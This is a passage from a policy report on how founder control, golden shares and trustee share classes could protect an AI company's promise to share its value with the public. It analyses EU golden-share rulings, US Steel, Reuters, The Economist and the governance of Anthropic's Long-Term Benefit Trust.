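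Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument holds for the average company, according to the findings on company age, but those findings don't show which founders are still valuable in year ten. Renewal by vote handles this problem reasonably well, because investors can keep a founder who is still performing.

Neither argument applies well to a sharing commitment. Goshen and Hamdani defend founders whose plans investors will eventually profit from, but investors would never recover a gift of 10% of the company's value to the public. If unaffiliated shareholders decided on renewal, they would have a financial reason to remove a founder for intending to keep the promise. A seven-year sunset could also give them control long before a windfall payment came due.

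### When the founder has made the promise

Founder control is very effective against a hostile bid. No bidder can outvote Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX, however much it offers the other shareholders. Special voting rights can protect a nonprofit in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considered giving its nonprofit board such rights to fend off a $97 billion offer from Musk.

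But the same votes let a founder abandon the promise even if no outsider bids for the company. After dropping its PBC status, xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's filing describes both acquisitions as transactions between companies under common control. A sharing commitment at xAI would have had to survive all three changes, and its survival would have depended more on Musk's intentions than on any takeover defence.

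A public fund with ordinary shares could do little to stop a founder who holds most of the votes. If it owned 10% of Meta in one-vote shares, it would have about 4.5% of the votes. The board that the founder elects would decide its dividends. Alphabet paid about $10 billion in dividends in 2025, at almost the same rate on every class. A fund with 10% of Alphabet would have received about $1 billion that year, on a stake worth more than $400 billion at the June 2026 share price.

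If founders' shares carry ten votes each but convert to one vote when donated to the public, the gift reduces the founders' control, and the recipient gets only a tenth of the votes they give up. On those terms, Zuckerberg could give away about 110 million Meta shares, nearly a third of his holding and worth about $73 billion at the end of 2025, before losing his voting majority. To give away more and keep his majority, he would need another source of votes. Anthropic's co-founders have one in Class F, a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights. Lichtenberg says it lets each of them keep a say in that vote after giving away 98% of their shares.

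A founder can also donate shares but keep control of their votes. Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, owns about 639,000 Meta shares. Zuckerberg has sole power to vote and sell them but no financial interest in them. This lets a charity benefit without weakening the founder's control, but the charity cannot use the votes to hold him to a promise.

Death or incapacity eventually ends even a sincere founder's control. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite Viacom, a media company whose controlling shareholder, Sumner Redstone, was in his nineties when a court fight began over his mental competence. If a charter lets high-vote shares pass to relatives or family trusts, people who never made the founder's promise may inherit the power to end it. SpaceX's charter reserves any new Class B shares for Musk, his family and certain related entities. If the founder's shares instead convert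 to one vote each at death, control passes to the other investors, who gain from every dollar the company does not pay to the public.

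## Golden shares: a veto over named decisions

A founder's promise can lapse when the founder loses interest, sells or dies. A company can guard against some of this, without taking control away from its founders or investors, by issuing a *golden share*. This is a share, often a single one, that carries a veto over specified decisions and has little or no economic value. Whoever runs the company still chooses its directors, products and prices, but needs the holder's consent for those decisions.

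### How the veto works

*Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) examines two small Delaware PBCs, the clothing manufacturer Ziel and the art marketplace Creative Action Network. Managers and other insiders hold the votes. Investors hold preferred shares, which can earn dividends but carry no ordinary vote. A foundation holds the golden share, which carries no ordinary vote and no right to profits.

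The foundation can veto any sale or liquidation of the company or its assets. It can also veto charter amendments that would change the company's public benefit, alter the rights of its shares or give votes to outsiders. The golden share also lets the foundation stop the company from ending its PBC status, which a simple majority of the voting shares can do in an ordinary Delaware PBC. If xAI had issued a share on similar terms, its holder could have stopped xAI from dropping its PBC status in 2024.

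The two charters require the share's holder to be a trust, foundation or tax-exempt body whose own rules require it to use the veto for the share's purpose, and whose decision-makers cannot benefit from its decisions. The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss body that promotes this kind of ownership, holds the share in such companies. Its own charter requires it to veto an attempted sale, so it has much less discretion than a trustee who can weigh each offer.

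A company with a golden share must get the holder's consent before it carries out any of the named decisions. The US president holds US Steel's golden share, and the company's charter requires written consent from the president or a designee and treats any of these actions as void without it. A void merger has no legal effect, which is a stronger remedy than damages afterwards. The holder is also enforcing a right attached to its own share, so the 2% threshold for suing the directors of a public benefit corporation should not apply.

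A golden share can end on a set date, or the company can redeem it (buy it back and cancel it). The charter should require the holder's consent to redemption. Otherwise the board can avoid a veto by redeeming the share first.

No court has tested the whole model. Thomas thinks the veto itself is probably lawful in Delaware, because no recognised public policy gives stockholders an inalienable right to sell a company. Bankruptcy is the main exception. Some American lenders have taken golden shares that let them block a borrower from filing for bankruptcy, and federal courts have struck down several of these. So an AI company that ran out of money could probably file without the holder's consent, and might then sell its models to pay its creditors.

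A veto holder cannot force a board to act, so the veto is no help if the board never proposes to pay the public anything. Thomas's account of Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how much a company can change without being sold. Etsy listed its shares in 2015 with an elaborate social mission. Two years later, after investors complained about slow growth, its board fired the chief executive. The company then replaced its mission statement with a short slogan and disbanded the team that oversaw the mission. A board can generally do all of this without selling the company or amending its charter, so a veto over sales and charter amendments would not have prevented these changes.

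Ziel and Creative Action Network deal with this problem by denying investors any vote on directors. This protects managers who believe in the mission from removal by investors, but also protects those who have lost interest in it. It also makes raising money harder. Ziel's founder said many investors were reluctant to accept shares without votes, which would be a serious drawback for a company that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power.

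### State golden shares in Europe

European governments began using golden shares in the 1980s to keep some control over the state-owned companies they were selling. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* counts 24 British companies with such shares besides BAA, the airports operator. The British government could use them to block foreign takeovers and asset sales, and to determine the nationality of directors.

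The European Commission challenged many of these rights as restrictions on the free movement of capital between member states, and the European Court of Justice mostly agreed.

| Ruling | What the state could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2002 | Limit foreign holdings in privatised companies and require a minister's approval above a ceiling | Unlawful |
| Belgium, 2002 | Use special rights in two gas and pipeline companies | Lawful |
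| United Kingdom (BAA), 2003 | Refuse consent to a winding-up or the sale of an airport; nobody could own more than 15% of the voting shares | Unlawful |
| Spain, 2003 | Refuse approval for mergers, break-ups and some asset sales at privatised companies | Unlawful |
| Germany (Volkswagen), 2007 | Appoint four supervisory directors and rely on special voting rules | Unlawful |
| Portugal (Portugal Telecom), 2010 | Veto changes to the articles and other important decisions | Unlawful |

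The European Court of Justice's reasoning in *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003) is a useful guide to drafting. The court allows a state to keep some influence over a privatised company that provides strategic or public services. But the state's veto must go no further than necessary and rest on objective criteria that the company knows in advance, and anyone the veto affects must be able to challenge it in court.

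Spain failed this test because its officials had very broad discretion, and investors could not tell when they would refuse. The Spanish system's ten-year expiry made no difference. Britain argued that BAA's share was a matter of private company law and did not restrict access to the market. The court rejected both arguments, and Britain had chosen not to offer a public-interest justification. The court upheld the Belgian rights because they were much narrower. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Belgium* (2002), the government could oppose only particular decisions about strategic assets, within a strict time limit, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

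The state of Lower Saxony owned about a fifth of Volkswagen, so the company's arrangement was not a golden share in the strict sense. A special law capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and required an 80% majority for important resolutions, so a holder of 20% could block them. Germany defended the law as a way to protect workers and small shareholders. The European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007) records that Germany could not explain why those aims required these powers. Germany revised the law, and the court later ruled that Germany had fully complied, according to Gardner Business Media's *Germany Prevails in “VW Law” Challenge*.

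Portugal Telecom is a clear case of a government using its veto. In 2010, its shareholders voted overwhelmingly to sell its stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator, to the Spanish company Telefónica for €7.15 billion. The government used its 500 golden shares to block the sale, but an EU court ruled those shares illegal about a week later. Some analysts still expected the government to seek concessions from Telefónica (City AM, *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU*).

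These cases restrict governments within the European Union. They don't prevent an American company from issuing a golden share, and they probably don't apply in the same way to a European company that voluntarily gives one to a private foundation. But an EU government that wanted a veto over a domestic AI developer would have to define that veto narrowly.

### The US government's share in US Steel

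The American government took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for nearly $15 billion. According to the law firm Cravath, the golden share is a single Class G share that nobody can sell or transfer and that brings no economic benefit. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was not normal for the government to take shares in companies it reviews.

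The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* reports that US Steel needs President Trump's consent to change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, move its legal home abroad, cut promised investment, close plants before certain dates, or make a material acquisition of a competing American business. Trump holds these powers personally while in office, after which they pass to the Commerce and Treasury departments.

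The share also carries a board seat. The companies' summary, quoted in Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, describes this as a right to appoint an "independent" director. Trump's (2025) *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* gave the seat to a lawyer at the Commerce Department and designated one of the department's under secretaries to handle requests for consent.

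The government used its leverage within three months. In September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. According to Transport Topics (2025), the White House said it had blocked the plan by threatening to invoke the golden share. US Steel reversed its decision without a formal refusal from the government, and said it had found a way to keep processing slabs there.

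In Granite City, the veto also worked much like an order to keep operating, because the list covered closing or idling a plant. This suggests that a veto over stopping payments to the public can protect payments already being made under the charter, although it cannot start them.

Chinese state bodies have bought *special management shares*, usually about 1% of a company, in units of large internet firms. In 2021, one such body took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Unlike the US Steel share, such a stake carries an ordinary claim on profits, but the state values it mainly for the say it gives over the business. When the US government announced the US Steel share, the former Treasury and Commerce official Jim Secreto said the United States would object if China demanded the same of an American investor, according to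 Reuters' *Golden share in US Steel could scare off foreign investors*.

### Reuters, The Economist and the 1% veto

Private companies have used golden shares for decades, mostly to protect a purpose that investors might abandon. When the news agency Reuters listed in London in 1984, it created a single £1 Founders Share and gave it to a company run by trustees, who were to uphold the Trust Principles of 1941. The first principle forbids Reuters from passing to "any one interest, group or faction".

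Reuters had a golden share meant to keep any single interest from controlling the company. In May 2007, the Canadian information company Thomson bid $17.6 billion for Reuters, and the trustees approved the deal. The combined company was expected to be slightly ahead of Bloomberg, then the market leader in financial data, according to Wardell's *Reuters OKs $17.6 billion takeover by Thomson*. A year later, the Thomson family's holding company had about 54% of the votes, according to The Baron's *Thomson family raises its stake* (2008).

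After the trustees consented, the Trust Principles carried over to the merged company, where the trustees still hold a Founders Share. Their chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, told The Baron (2013), a website for current and former Reuters staff, that he would recommend using the share to stop a sale of the editorial business, though he called this his "guess". A guardian with discretion can find a buyer acceptable if the buyer pledges to respect the mission, even when the written rule weighs against the sale. For a sharing commitment, the equivalent would be a buyer who promises to pay the public later.

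The merger also showed that a golden share binds only the company that issued it. Thomson Reuters at first had two listed companies, one Canadian and one in London. When it planned to end the London listing in 2009, it proposed to redeem and cancel the London company's Founders Share. The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) reports that this worried former staff until the editor-in-chief said that the trustees would carry on. An AI company's golden share would need an equivalent at any new parent company, or the parent could take decisions that the holder could not block.

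The Economist combines trustees' consent with limits on ownership. Its constitution forbids anyone from gaining a majority of the shares or casting more than 20% of the votes. Independent trustees appoint the editor, and certain corporate decisions need their consent (The News International, *Canadian billionaire buys 300m stake in The Economist*). In March 2026, the Canadian financier Stephen Smith agreed to buy 26.9% of the group from Lynn Forester de Rothschild and her family. The sale needed the approval of all four trustees and the board (Scottish Financial Review, *Canadian billionaire buys 27% stake in The Economist*, 2026). Smith publicly supported the paper's editorial independence.

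Consent rules seem to work well here because the trustees can keep out a buyer who would interfere with the paper, but the rules don't help get money out of the company. Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* reports that Rothschild argued unsuccessfully for higher profit margins and larger dividends before deciding to sell. If a shareholder with more than a quarter of the equity could not win larger payments, a trustee with only a veto would be unlikely to do better.

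The Purpose Foundation promotes a more general version called *steward-ownership*, in which the people who work in a business control it and nobody can sell that control for personal gain. In the foundation's veto share model, these stewards hold 99% of the votes and no economic rights, while an independent nonprofit holds the other 1% and a veto over certain changes to the articles. The stewards therefore cannot vote on their own to sell control. The nonprofit can stay small and cheap to run because it has to act only when someone proposes one of those changes.

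### Proposals for AI companies

In 2025 and 2026, the prominent American proposals for a public share in AI companies were for equity, which brings profits, rather than a pure veto. The term "golden share" can mislead here, because R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses it for a partial equity stake. The paper objects to such stakes because it holds that government ownership of technology companies leads to stagnation and cronyism.

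The largest proposal is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government 50% of AI companies, as Ma (2026) reports. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz suggest that the government receive shares in place of a traditional corporate tax. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, says their main aim is to raise money to deal with mass layoffs and other harms from AI.

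OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a smaller stake of 5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion.

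Any of these plans could include a golden share, though none requires one. A public fund with 5% of the equity could not stop the holders of the other 95% from voting for a sale or a new charter. A veto over changes to the fund's own rights would protect it and barely constrain anyone who intended to honour those rights.

### Could a government use the veto for other ends?

Many critics object more to the power that comes with a public stake than to the public's share of the money. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government (Fortune, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) argues that once the government owns stakes in private companies, the remaining fight is over who uses the resulting power and for what. It counts roughly 20 companies in which the Trump administration already holds a stake, including the chipmaker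 Intel.

Golden shares are especially open to this objection. Their holder has no money at stake, so a government can block a valuable merger until it gets something unrelated. With an AI company, that might be a new data centre in a swing state, or a model that declines to criticise the government. Granite City is only a mild example, because keeping plants open was among the share's stated purposes, but it shows that a threat can be enough. In that case, there may be no formal decision for a court to review. A commitment due in 2060 would also have to last through eight more presidential elections, and any of the winners might see the share differently.

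One reply is that governments already have many ways to influence companies. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington had delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model, which the government could do without a share. This weakens the objection only slightly, because a regulator usually has to act under a statute and treat similar companies alike, whereas a golden share lets its holder put pressure on one company in private.

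A stronger reply is that the veto can be drafted better. Under the European court's test, a holder may refuse only on published grounds and must defend the refusal in court. This would rule out most of the abuse that critics fear, because the holder would have little room to trade its consent for something else. The company can also give the share to an independent body such as the Purpose Foundation, though that body might consent too easily, as the Reuters trustees arguably did. On balance, the objection is convincing against a broad veto held by a president but fairly weak against a narrow one held by a foundation.

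### A veto for the $1 trillion company

Suppose that the Delaware PBC from the first section, worth $1 trillion, wants to protect its promise of 10% to the public with a golden share alone. Private investors own all the equity and elect every director. An independent foundation holds one share with no economic value, and the charter forbids the company to do any of the following without its written consent:

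1. Merge, liquidate, or sell or exclusively license substantially all of its assets.
2. Pay a dividend or buy back shares, unless it pays the public $1 for every $9 that goes to investors.
3. Give up its PBC status, move its legal home, or amend or redeem the golden share.

The foundation must consent to a sale once the buyer has set aside 10% of the price for the public, and it may not ask for anything else. This prevents the foundation from using its veto as leverage for other purposes and makes it harder for a buyer to win its consent with vague promises.

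If a buyer now offers $1,500 billion in a merger, the public gets $150 billion and the investors get $1,350 billion. The investors accept, because they would otherwise own a company worth $1,000 billion. But if the offer is $1,050 billion, they would get only $945 billion, so investors who expect never to pay the public if they keep the company would rather keep it. They will sell only if 90% of the price is more than $1,000 billion, so the offer must be above about $1,111 billion. The veto therefore brings in money only when investors gain more from a decision on the list than they have to pay the public for it.

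The draft also does not cover someone who buys shares directly from the investors, because the company does nothing that requires consent. BAA's 15% ceiling on voting shares was meant to close this gap. A similar limit would help, but it would have to exempt existing large holders and might make the shares harder to sell.

The veto does not stop tunnelling either. An inflated payment to an affiliate counts as an ordinary purchase rather than a dividend, so the public does not get its $1 for every $9. Adding contracts with affiliates to the list of decisions subject to veto would catch the obvious cases, but the foundation would then need staff who could judge a fair price for computing power.

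The most serious gap in the veto is that the company can delay payouts by reinvesting its profits, which never requires consent. Investors who want cash sooner can sell their shares, but the public has nothing to sell.

A payment written into the charter would close much of this gap. According to Thomas, Creative Action Network's charter requires the company to pay investors a set percentage of after-tax earnings, up to a cap, once annual revenue reaches a milestone. An AI company could owe the public 10% of its after-tax earnings on similar terms, and the golden share could block repeal of the clause. If the company earned $50 billion a year after tax, the public would receive $5 billion a year without anyone proposing a dividend. The public would then hold an economic right as well as a veto, though controllers could still understate the earnings.

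## Trustee shares: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The holder of a golden share can block a decision but cannot make a board start paying the public. Someone who chooses the board might be able to do so. In a *trustee share class*, trustees with no financial stake in a company hold shares that let them elect some or all of its directors. The most prominent example is Anthropic's Class T, a single share held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It lets the trust elect four of the company's seven directors but gives it no claim on profits.

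On paper this is close to design B from the first section, in which a trust without equity elects four of seven directors. The sums at stake are also similar. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that values the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The main difference is that investors fill the other three seats in design B, whereas at Anthropic the seven co-founders have most of the votes for those seats.

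### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic created Class T shares in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit when a decision had effects far beyond the company. Some of those directors would be chosen by five trustees who had no financial interest in Anthropic and had backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

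The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Morley and colleagues say this would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

Earlier versions of the charter contained a less visible limit. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the LessWrong forum, reports that certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, once needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred stockholders, who in start-ups are usually venture investors. Three directors out of five are 60%, and four out of seven are about 57%, so the trust's directors could never have approved these matters without help from a director the trust had not chosen. The charter in force just before the listing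 no longer had this rule, though loops thinks a private agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers.

The right to fill a seat also gives the trust little control while the seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and on 7 October the trust had still not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but didn't have one. During those months Anthropic amended its charter and prepared to give its co-founders a majority of the general vote. The delay came at a bad time, though it may only reflect how long it takes to recruit a good director.

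### Who votes on what

The listing brought in a new charter with five classes of stock. The descriptions of rights below come from Lichtenberg and from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public.

| Class | Holder | General vote | Directors | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | None | Elects and removes four | No |
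| F (one share) | The co-founders' company | 50.1% | Has most of the votes for the other three | No |
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | 49.9%, split among all Class A shares | Has the remaining votes for those three | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only certain limited matters | None of the seven seats is reserved for it | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | None | Yes |

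The *general vote* covers matters put to all stockholders, such as a merger or a shareholder proposal. Class F always has 50.1% of this vote, so Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without weakening the founders' control. But at Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold ten-vote shares, a founder's percentage of the votes falls as the company sells more voting stock. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

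The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, or 1.68 billion in all. At the offer price of $83, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares. If roughly a third of them are non-voting Class N, the founders own around 14% of Class A. That would add about 7 percentage points to their 50.1%, giving them about 57% of the general vote.

The buyers in the public offering have far less. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83, including those the underwriting banks had an option to buy. On the same estimate of the share count, the buyers paid about $94 billion for roughly 5% of the general vote. Even someone who bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, would have only 49.9% of that vote. That buyer could not elect any director as long as the founders agreed among themselves.

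The founders gained control of a board seat when Anthropic listed. Before then, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats, so investors have lost the one seat that was clearly theirs, and the founders can choose Razavi's successor.

Neither the founders nor the trust can sell the company alone. A merger first needs the board's approval, which the trust's four directors can refuse. It then goes to a stockholder vote, where Class F can defeat it. The founders also can't vote out the trust's directors, because only the trust elects and removes them.

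### The trust seat with an extra approval

Zinner reports that one of the trust's four director seats requires additional approval, so the trust's vote alone cannot fill it.

This approval requirement matters because the trust has a majority of only one. If a candidate isn't approved, the trust can propose another, but the seat stays empty until someone is approved. The board then has three trust directors and three elected by the general vote, as it did after Kreps resigned. If the new charter still lets the chief executive break ties, he, a founder, would have the deciding vote on any matter in which he had no conflict of interest. The power to refuse a candidate can therefore matter almost as much as the power to appoint one. It also encourages the trust to nominate someone uncontroversial for that seat, who may be the least willing of the four trust directors to insist on an expensive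 promise.

The check also reasonably gives investors some protection if the four directors run the company badly. The company is worth more than a trillion dollars, and the directors are chosen by a handful of people with no financial stake in it. But when the trust chooses four of seven directors, a check on one is enough to put its majority in doubt. If it chose five of eight, it would still have a majority of four to three while the fifth awaited approval.

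In October 2026, the directors known to hold seats were:

| Director | Background | Who elected them before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors' representative | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, lead independent director | The trust |
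| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |

Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. So the trust's directors held every seat on at least one committee.

### When the founders disagree or leave

The seven co-founders hold Class F through a limited liability company and must decide together how to vote it. Lichtenberg reports that if no majority of them agrees, its votes are split in the same way as the Class A votes.

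Suppose the founders are deadlocked over a merger that the board supports, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favour. The founders' 50.1% then divides in the same proportion, with about 35.1 points for the merger and 15.0 against. Class A contributes 34.9 points for and 15.0 against, so the merger gets 70% of the total, as if Class F did not exist. A split among the founders therefore lets the Class A holders decide, and they would gain from ending a sharing commitment. An outsider who wanted the founders' votes for a deal would only need to divide the founders rather than persuade them to support it.

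Class F lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days, so five have to leave. This protects against the death or departure of any one founder, a weakness of ordinary founder control. But if only three founders are left and they decide by majority, two people can direct 50.1% of the general vote.

When Class F is gone, the Class A holders have the whole general vote. According to KSL, Anthropic's board then divides into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. An investor who buys most of Class A might therefore need three annual meetings to fill the three general seats, if each is in a different group. Many American companies once used such *staggered boards* to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large ones now elect every director annually.

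An investor who won all three seats would still be outnumbered by the trust's four directors. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust's position strengthens relative to the other voters when the founders leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while Class F lasts, and the trust to run it afterwards. A windfall payment might well come due then, which makes the selection of future trustees unusually important.

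### How the trust chooses its own members

The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. When it announced a new trustee in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that existing trustees made these appointments in consultation with the company.

Because trustees, not investors, decide who is reappointed, a trustee can support a large payment to the public without worrying that angry stockholders will refuse to renew their term. But one-year terms make trustees depend on one another. On a full trust of five, three who agree can decline to renew the other two and replace them within a year. If the trust also chooses directors by majority vote, those three, who would own none of the company and would not have been elected by any outsider, could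 determine who fills the trust's four board seats.

Anthropic also has some influence over the trust's choices. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust controls the board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on the nominating committee. She therefore learns of the trust's choices before they take effect. She has no formal power to stop them, but trustees who want a good relationship with management may prefer candidates she would welcome.

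Four of the five positions were filled in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also reports.

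Two of the four had therefore served for less than six months when Anthropic listed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic announced in January, was not on the October list. A two-two split among the four trustees would also prevent the trust from making an appointment.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for safety work. That is a reasonable worry about the release of a dangerous model, but less of one for a sharing commitment. Shah has spent years comparing ways to spend charitable money, and Bernanke is an expert on what a huge payment might do to an economy.

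### What the trust learns in advance

Class T also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain company actions. Loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares as two examples from the pre-listing charter.

The trust can stop a company decision through its directors, but this takes several steps. The trustees receive the notice, decide whether they object, and put any objection to the four directors they elected. If those directors disagree, the trustees can remove and replace them before the company acts. All of this has to happen within the notice period, and replacing the director whose seat needs an extra approval may take longer than that. Some accounts make this process sound like a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026, in German), for example, describes an opaque trust that can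 stop the company's decisions.

The directors don't have to obey the trustees, either. Each director owes duties to the corporation and has to make their own judgment. A director might sincerely conclude that a sale is best for everyone. The trust's power is much broader than that of the holder of US Steel's golden share, because the directors it elects can vote on anything that comes before the board, but it is less certain than a veto over any single decision.

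A notice rule might also not cover a broken sharing commitment, because a board that pays the public nothing for a year has not transferred a model or sold any shares. The trustees would have to notice the missed payments themselves and ask their directors about them.

### How stockholders can change or end the trust

The trust's power depends on two documents. Anthropic's charter specifies which directors the holder of the Class T share elects, and the trust agreement specifies who the trustees are and how they use the share. Opponents of the trust could try to change either document.

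The charter was the harder route before the listing. Loops found that stockholders could convert Class T into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes. The charter gave other stockholders no way to override the trust.

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the 2023 trust agreement, one of which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call it a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. It is a *kill switch* as this report uses the term, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders remove or disband the guardians. The required majority rose as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic reasoned that it would need to make fewer changes as it gained experience, while the stakes would get higher.

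Neither of these 2023 accounts gave the percentage. The current threshold has been reported as 85%, but this is unconfirmed. Even if that is correct, how safe the trust is depends heavily on which votes count towards the threshold. The table shows three possibilities, using the ownership figures above and Zinner's figures for Amazon (14.6% of all shares) and Google (13.4%).

| Votes that count towards 85% | What an override needs | Who could block it |
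|---|---|---|
| The general vote, including Class F | Class F and about 70% of Class A | The founders alone |
| Class A only | 85% of Class A | Holders of just over 15% of Class A; the founders have about 14% |
| All shares with a claim on profits (A and N) | 85% of those shares | Amazon and Google together, with 28% |

If Class F counts, the trust is safe from outside investors as long as the founders support it, because everyone else combined has only 49.9%. But if the founders turned against the trust, they would already have most of the votes needed to override it. If only Class A counts, the founders would need a few allies to block an override and the support of most public shareholders to pass one. In the last case, Amazon and Google could protect the trust, though it isn't obvious why they would.

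Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust, which would explain why Class E exists. Anthropic describes Class E only as voting on certain limited matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

If Mowshowitz is right, the kill switch that protected investors from the trustees in 2023 now, in 2026, lets insiders who know the company well overrule the trustees, perhaps without needing outside investors. That is probably good for Anthropic's safety mission, since many employees joined because of that mission. It is less reassuring for a sharing commitment, because employees who own Class A shares would, like other stockholders, pay for part of any gift to the public. Employees also depend on the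 founders for their jobs, so their votes are not a fully independent check on the founders.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. KSL reports that if someone not bound by the mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though these would do little to make the directors pay.

### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust is Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that the public had no good reason to believe the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could change the trust without its consent, and Anthropic would not say how large a majority they needed. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach that majority. Even if they never tried,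 trustees might avoid provoking them for fear of losing their powers.

Stein-Perlman also pointed to an odd rule about who can enforce the trust. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take its trustees to court. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, so someone else must be able to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

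Several of these points look weaker now. The trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board by 2027, but it gained that right early and has used it to appoint directors with substantial reputations of their own. Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares, so they cannot overrule the trust through the general vote, though their shares could affect the outcome if the override counts every share. The 61% rule, which would have kept the trust's directors from acting alone on some matters, was removed from the charter before the listing.

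The complaint about secrecy lasted longer. More than two years after Stein-Perlman's post, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Loops also saw signs in the charter that the trust was party to a separate, unpublished voting agreement, which might have bound it to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic then filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its listing papers, so outsiders can now check their terms.

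The enforcement rule is still a problem, and it is worse for a sharing commitment than for most of the trust's other work. If the trustees let a promised payment lapse, the members of the public who lose the money cannot sue, because they are not beneficiaries. The company and its large stockholders might be able to sue, but they would keep the money, so they would have a much stronger reason to sue if the trustees pushed for too generous a payment.

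The threat of an override also remains, although it now seems to come mainly from the founders and employees. Calling the trust "powerless" is too strong, because it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. But appointing respected executives with the founders' goodwill is weak evidence of what the trust would do in a conflict with the founders. A harder test would be a decision that costs the founders, employees and investors a lot of money at once, such as paying out a large share of the company's gains.

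### What the trust can do for a sharing commitment

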